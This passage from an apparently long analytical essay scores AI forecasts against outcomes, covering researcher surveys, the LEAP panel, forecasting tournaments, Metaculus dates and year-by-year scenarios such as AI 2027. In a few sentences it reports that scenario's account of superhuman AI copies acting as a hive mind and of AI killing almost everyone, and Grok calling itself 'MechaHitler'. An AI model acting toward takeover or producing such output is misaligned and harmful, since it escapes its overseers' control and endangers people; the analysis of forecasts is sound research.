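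Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so the median could change because different people reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is designed to question the same people repeatedly over three years. Its experts include computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public.

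LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a system on sale that matches top professionals at nearly all desk work. In the survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the 2042 date for HLMI. HLMI should arrive later because it is in most respects the harder standard, since it includes physical work. The LEAP respondents also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, when AI was much better. However, the two groups are different people, and the LEAP question is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. The discrepancy is another reason not to take a survey's date literally.

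The same survey included questions about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median predictions for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a similar average rate for 2019 to 2025, but METR also found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every three months since 2024, so the panel was predicting a marked slowdown. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some panelists may have answered without knowing about it.

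The experts' longer forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That is only one and a quarter doublings from their 2026 median of 3.4 hours, so each doubling after 2026 would take about two and a half years or more. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. Medians from separate questions need not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many experts did not check one answer against the other.

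The panel's experts also disagree widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave a 30% chance. If mathematicians accept the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the first forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49. Alpöge's part in the proof wouldn't change these scores, because the question also counts proofs that AI substantially helped with.

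The average LEAP expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" AI scenario best matched events. Wladawsky-Berger reports this widely repeated result as a 23% chance of the scenario by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute has since restored the wording the experts saw, which asked about panelists' judgments. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow could give the same answer if they thought 23% of their colleagues would misjudge it.

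### Who answers and who is missing

The AI Impacts surveys are most often criticized for their low response rates. A commenter called lilly, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This addresses the concern well for the risk estimates, but much less well for the predicted dates. The post also argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people, but the sample could still be biased because 85%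 of those invited didn't respond.

AI Impacts measured one response bias that affects the dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. If they made up half of invitees, correcting for this would move the combined date about one year earlier. More heavily cited researchers also replied less often.

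The bigger problem is probably whom the surveys invite. Portfolio reports that the team behind the latest survey considers researchers at the leading AI companies likely to be underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the predicted date earlier, but it would also add more people with a financial interest in early dates.

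Other samples give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 under almost the same definition. Many were in the first few years of an AI career. The group was also unusually worried about AI, and people with such views may be more likely to enter a forecasting survey.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The median answer was three to five years. The poll used a less demanding definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, and its sample was too small for precise estimates. More than half of the respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough,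 so even those who expect it soon may disagree about how it will arrive.

### Whether researchers are learning or lagging behind

The researchers' date for HLMI has moved earlier in every new survey. If each revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, three in a row would go in the same direction one time in four, so the direction alone proves little, and the timing of the revisions is more informative.

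The predicted date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, had been available since 2020. It then moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT became famous and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered a wider choice of venues, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinions. Many researchers apparently changed their forecasts only when the evidence became very hard to ignore.

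Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for all occupations moved 48. If researchers had based their HLMI forecasts on their expectations for individual tasks, at least some of the task forecasts would normally have moved more. They may instead have changed their general impression of AI, or they may have become more confident that skills in one area would carry over to others, which the task questions would not measure.

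The date in the next survey will probably be earlier than 2042, but that alone would not show a persistent error. The respondents answered in December 2024 and could not have known what AI would do in 2026, so their forecasts could have been rational at the time and still be out of date.

LEAP can be a better test because it surveys the same people every few months. If their dates keep moving earlier even when AI does only what they predicted, they are changing their minds without new evidence. They are learning from evidence if the dates move only after surprises, and sometimes move later. Their forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 are among the first that can be used to measure those surprises.

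## Forecasting tournaments and year-ahead forecasts that were scored

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score those forecasts once they know the outcomes. These scores are the best evidence of how well anyone predicts AI, but so far they cover about three years at most. Skilled forecasters do much better than the public, yet they have mostly underestimated what AI would achieve.

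### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome.

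Four of those outcomes were milestones in AI. Three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to what happened:

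| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

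Both groups forecast the four outcomes badly, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every one. Each outcome alone favours the experts by only between two to one and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but they all depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined odds should be lower.

The Olympiad result also exaggerates the forecasters' caution. The question asked what year AI would win gold, so it could have an outcome by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. The dated milestones in the researcher surveys have the same problem. The benchmark results don't, because a benchmark has a top score at any date.

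In climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

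The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. These opposite results may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and they suggest that neither group could reliably tell which technologies would move quickly. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance.

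A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend formula, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

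### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed people who expected AI to advance much faster. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). This is the group described earlier, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

During those weeks OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which raised the best scores on several of the tests. The starting values in the table therefore differ for early and late respondents. Epoch AI published the results:

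| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
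| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by about ten percentage points on average. A forecast of no change after o3 would have missed by about 30. The no-change formula does poorly on AI benchmarks, where scores can double in a year, although it was hard to beat in the persuasion tournament.

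The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench look more accurate than they were. FrontierMath forecasts made before o3 were well below the eventual score, and those made afterwards were somewhat above it. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall median was within a point of the result. RE-Bench averages scores over seven problems, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong human solution. The winning score of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score possible.

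The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to flaws in the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and had memorised none of the flawed ones would score roughly 84%. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that flawed problems had held scores to about 80%, because previous analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

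Respondents' forecasts were further off for Cybench than for any other benchmark. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and identified two likely causes. Some respondents said the tasks would be hard for AI, but didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought AI laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, since skill at these tasks suggests skill at real cyberattacks and could bring scrutiny. This second group seems to have been wrong about how the laboratories would behave.

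The revenue forecast was the least accurate, at little more than half the outcome. Part of the error came from the question, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss. The rest came from forecasters not expecting revenue to grow 4.8 times in a year.

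Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with the lower total for the year, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their answer, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the total. Anyone who multiplied the starting figure would also have reached the same number whichever measure they had in mind.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. The respondents had a long series of test scores to work from but little sales data, so their revenue ranges should have been wider.

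The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for the rating of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mostly because respondents didn't expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

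Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made much the same revenue error. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. She says people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

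### Forecasts for 2026 so far

The AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave 25 January as the closing date. The whole survey can't be scored yet because the forecasts run to the end of December, but Cotra, one of the best forecasters of 2025, made predictions for 2026 that allow an early check.

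Her median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than $300 billion. Lee reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone went from about $30 billion at the start of the year to about $105 billion by late summer. Anthropic's rate has since reached roughly $80 billion, so the total has probably passed her median already. If so, she has underestimated revenue two years running, though this time the total is well within her range.

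Cotra's median forecast for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, was 169. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, according to Epoch AI, so that forecast looks good. Her third forecast, a METR time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate, may be impossible to judge, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had warned that METR would need new tasks.

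She was also about 80% confident that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October probably refutes this, which would give her a Brier score of 0.64. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel may also have underestimated AI progress. Lee notes that by 8 May METR had already measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours the panel's experts expected by December.

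### A report that grades itself

The State of AI Report (2026) has published predictions for the coming year since 2018 and graded 69 of them. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The latest year has by far the lowest share of full hits, two in ten, which may be because the predictions were worse or the grading was stricter.

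The report reasonably argues that its record shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its predictions name unusual events. But it gives no probabilities, so readers can't calculate a Brier score or tell a bold prediction that narrowly missed from a careless one. Some of its correct predictions were also that little would happen, such as limited progress on global AI governance or rivals failing to weaken Nvidia's position.

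Its results by subject cover the 59 predictions it had graded by July 2026:

| Subject | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

These differences are suggestive at most. If one investment miss had been a hit, the score for investment would have risen from 38% to 63%, the same as research. The hardware result isn't evidence that progress in chips is hard to predict. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with its verdict, and all eight under "hardware" concern companies, deals, share prices or trade, rather than how fast a chip would be or when a factory would open. The misses include a market value of $500 billion for ASML, which makes the machines that print chips,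 and a wave of takeovers among chip start-ups.

The report says its failed predictions more often got the timing wrong than the direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2024 it also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

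The report publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can check the grading, and some grades are generous. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It counted this as a hit, citing a Google model that missed both targets, with 89.53% accuracy and about a fifth as many parameters. It also gave a partial hit to a prediction that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 American election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

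The report also says that it never edits a prediction's wording after publication. Yet its own list notes that the 2024 edition broadened a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, so that building one would also count. The graders then counted the prediction as a hit, citing reports that Altman was raising money and large cloud companies' design of their own chips. Counting both this prediction and the one on image recognition as misses would lower the share of full hits only from 48% to 45%. The record is still useful, but its graders at least sometimes decide close cases in their own favour.

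The 2025 predictions show why numbers are useful in a forecast. The report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start to buy things, but neither figure was confirmed, so the report recorded a miss. Lee considers this the most useful prediction on that year's list because its failure showed that the trend was real but still small.

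"AGI 2027", the last of the nine open predictions, breaks the report's rule that each should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Lee allows that leaving AGI undefined could be more honest, since whoever picks the definition largely picks the answer. But another prediction on the list would be a better test of the idea behind it. In that prediction, an autonomous team of AI systems sets its own agenda and beats human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Someone would still have to decide what counts as winning, but people could argue about an actual result.

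### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's medians show how opinion changed between surveys. The site has asked about two versions of AGI. "Weakly general AI" must be a single system that can, among other things, answer the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from an image and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" must also assemble a car from instructions and survive two hours of questions from people trying to expose it as a machine.

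| When Metaculus showed the median | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the latest ones from Metaculus itself. The date for the general system moved earlier by about 25 years in roughly one year, as language models improved. Since then, each date has moved both earlier and later, so the latest move is little help in predicting the next.

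80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains why the forecast date for the general system slipped by more than two years during 2025. Developers had trained o3 and similar models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Enthusiasts hoped the skill would spread to messier work such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which costs more each time and can't grow a hundredfold again without far more chips. Opinion swung back in February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI released much better coding models on the same day. The author thought both swings had probably gone too far.

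Between July and October 2026, the forecast date for the general system moved two years earlier. OpenAI's mathematical results came out in that period and are a plausible cause. But the question also requires robotic assembly, so forecasters who moved the date for that reason must either expect the progress to spread to robots or not have had the question's full criteria in mind.

Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that its users don't always reconcile their answers. In October 2026 they expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. That would be January 2030, ten months before they expected the first general AI system. This order is strange, though some of it could be consistent, since a superintelligent program might not meet the robot requirement at first. Fewer people also answered the superintelligence question.

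The lower end of the range for weakly general AI is also odd. Metaculus reports the dates by which its users see a 25% and a 75% chance, and on 26 October the 25% date was 23 September, more than a month earlier. Either users saw a substantial chance that some system had already qualified without official confirmation, or many had not updated their forecasts. Laboratories have little commercial reason to make their best model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date when this question closes may depend partly on when somebody runs the tests.

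In 2023, the median forecast was that weakly general AI had an even chance of arriving by January 2026. Metaculus still listed the question as open in October. This miss is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters always expect AI too late, though a single miss at even odds doesn't discredit the forecast.

### From one year to ten

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI is "naively" on track for 2030. But respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

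Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects AGI fairly soon. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. If both forecast next year's scores correctly, they will earn the same points and still disagree about AGI. RE-Bench illustrates the dispute because its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many tasks at once.

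In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions did not correlate with beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about dates for AGI, and few of the 38 questions concerned AI. But forecasters with strong records also disagree about the dates. 80,000 Hours reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave general AI a 25% chance by about 2048. Samotsvety, another group with an excellent record, gave roughly 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Samotsvety answered in 2023, after ChatGPT, and its members had studied AI more closely, so some of the gap reflects differences in information and interest.

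Small errors in a growth rate also compound over time. With the outdated starting figure corrected, the AI Digest respondents still underestimated one year's revenue growth by a factor of 1.4. The same error every year for ten years would compound to a factor of about 28. Revenue can't be expected to grow nearly fivefold a year for a decade, but errors compound in the same way in any forecast that extends a growth rate, including one for the length of tasks AI can complete.

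A good one-year record shows that a forecaster understands the current trend and is honest about uncertainty. It is a reason to trust their next one-year forecast, and perhaps a two-year one. A bad record can be more informative about their long-term forecasts, if those depend on the belief that proved wrong. The tournament's superforecasters gave only about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. They made that forecast in the same months as their 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold. The Olympiad result is a reason to raise the 1% estimate, though it doesn't show by how much.

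The experts in the tournament gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by about nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

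## Year-by-year scenarios checked against events

People can check the early years of a year-by-year AI scenario against events long before its final prediction comes due. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, more than two years before the investor letter in which he predicted superintelligence in 2028. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. All three correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly, but progress on most measures has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

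### The scenarios of 2021 and 2024

Kokotajlo's first story, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, runs from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. They say it also predicted two techniques behind today's reasoning models: chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and the use of more computing power while a model works on an answer. Its forecast for the board game Diplomacy was too slow. It had AI matching expert players in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

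Kokotajlo's team concedes that the story "got many things wrong". It gave AI propaganda a large role, but the blog Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". The team itself chose which hits to mention, so the list doesn't give a hit rate.

*Situational Awareness* argued that more computing power and better algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain together. Aschenbrenner thought that extending this trend made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Nathan Delisle audited the computing claims in June 2025, and Jamie Harris reviewed the whole essay in March 2026. A third grader, who runs a website that tracks the essay's predictions and relied heavily on Claude for research, gave these verdicts in mid-2026:

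| Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work | 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms improve tenfold a year | Every year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Late 2020s | Ahead of schedule |
| Open-source AI fades, leaving American companies a lasting lead | No fixed date | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
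| The US government starts its own AGI project | 2027–28 | Open |
| AI improves itself explosively | 2027–29 | Too early |

Whether the prediction about open-source AI was right depends on how one reads it. Free models trailed the best private ones by only three to six months, so they hadn't faded. But the best models were still private, and a commenter argued that investors saw a lasting advantage in that. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock down AI laboratories makes sense only if secrecy works.

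Using figures from the spring, the same grader thought AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. By late summer OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $105 billion, so that judgement is out of date unless Aschenbrenner meant a single company.

### What *AI 2027* predicted for 2025

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents can order food or add up a budget, but they often fail and few people use them regularly. By the end of the year, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and has trained a model using 200 times as much computing power as was used to train GPT-4. AI takes over much of coding in early 2026, and the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects a few months later.

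In the scenario, AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes the passage for November 2027, in which 400,000 copies of a superhuman system cooperate as "a near-perfect hive mind". In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that events were running about one month behind the scenario's claims for mid-2025, which it noted were the easiest to verify. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and judged most of those without numbers to be on schedule. As predicted, general-purpose agents struggled to find users, while coding agents spread fast. The clearest miss was the predicted gap between companies, since the leading American laboratory was at most about two months ahead.

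One debatable verdict concerns the story's prediction that chatbots would no longer do anything as extreme, unprompted, as telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it. At least one of the correct predictions also had little value as a forecast, since the team admits that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules "was already true at the time we published".

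### How the pace multiplier works

For predictions with numbers, the AI Futures Project calculates a pace multiplier:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it

The pace of events is the predicted time divided by the actual time, both counted from April 2025. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had its leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, after about two months, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six. The pace for this item is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

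OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, so the rise was about a fifth of the predicted gain.

The time horizon for coding tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve the team had published, which contained an error. Growth was therefore about on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which curve counts as the prediction.

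The uplift estimate shows a weakness in the method. After publication, the team decided it had overestimated how much AI was already helping research in April 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the year. AI had become more useful during those months, but comparing the new estimate with the original scenario showed almost no progress. A team member later gave the same explanation on Second Thoughts for a multiplier of only 17%.

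To get an overall figure, the team averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories by mean or median. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which the team summarised as roughly 65%. The simple average of all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so that one subject had nearly half the weight in the simple average.

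Suppose the seven computing predictions each had a pace of 90%, and the other eight, split evenly among four categories, each had a pace of 60%. The average of all 15 would be 74%, but the average of the five category averages would be 66%.

The team prefers the category figure because the team is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving, since it makes the scenario look less accurate. But the number of categories is also a choice, and splitting one in two would change the result.

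### Turning a pace into a date

If the pace stays constant, any date in the scenario can be converted:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, starting 1.75 years after April 2025 and ending 2.75 years after. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals stretch to 2.7 and 4.2 years, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

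The AI Futures Project thought even this was too early, because it expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. Including those slowdowns in its model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, the model left out the possibility that AI will speed up computer hardware design, which would make the dates earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75%, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 and superintelligence around the end of 2028. They also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark claims and the late-2025 computing claims, which may explain part of the increase. The difference between 65% and 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that AI sped up.

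The latest revision is much larger but concerns only one measure. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. It had taken about 19 months to reach the level the scenario projected for 24 months, roughly 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

All these conversions apply one multiplier to the whole scenario, but the first two years mostly involve ordinary progress, while the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. Progress could run at 90% of the predicted pace until then and the scenario could still be wrong about the takeoff, or progress could run at 65% and then catch up.

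### The scenario's numbers for 2026

The table compares the scenario's four main numbers for 2026 with the latest figures. The coding claim comes from the forecasting model published with the story.

| Claim | Latest figure | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | Anthropic: $68 billion, from third-quarter sales | Exceeded | Company filing, quarterly figure probably unaudited |
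| It is worth $2.5 trillion | Anthropic: about $1.5 trillion in late October | Behind before its stock market listing | Investors' estimates, unaudited |
| AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time | 3.1 hours in May | Far behind on published tests | METR, with tasks close to their limit |
| AI makes software research for AI 1.9 times as fast | Perhaps 2.4 times, at Anthropic | Probably ahead | Estimate based on METR's review, with much evidence withheld |

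#### Revenue and valuation

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Multiplying by four gives annual rates of $68 billion and $46 billion, so the company's annual rate probably passed $55 billion around the middle of the year. The more recent figure of roughly $80 billion comes from press reports. US rules require audits of a prospectus's annual accounts but not its quarterly ones. The first version of Anthropic's prospectus left the figure for annualised revenue blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

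Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion. Most of the company's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026 came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar contracts, so the loss is a poor measure of how its business is doing. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, nearly all on computing, so it depends on continued revenue growth.

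CNBC put Anthropic's value at $965 billion after a private funding round in May, Kahawatungu reports. Some investors put it at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Valuations that change this quickly are a poor guide to technical progress.

The company in the scenario was worth about 45 times its annual revenue, while in October Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Kokotajlo's team underestimated AI sales but overestimated how much investors would pay per dollar of revenue.

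#### Coding ability and uplift

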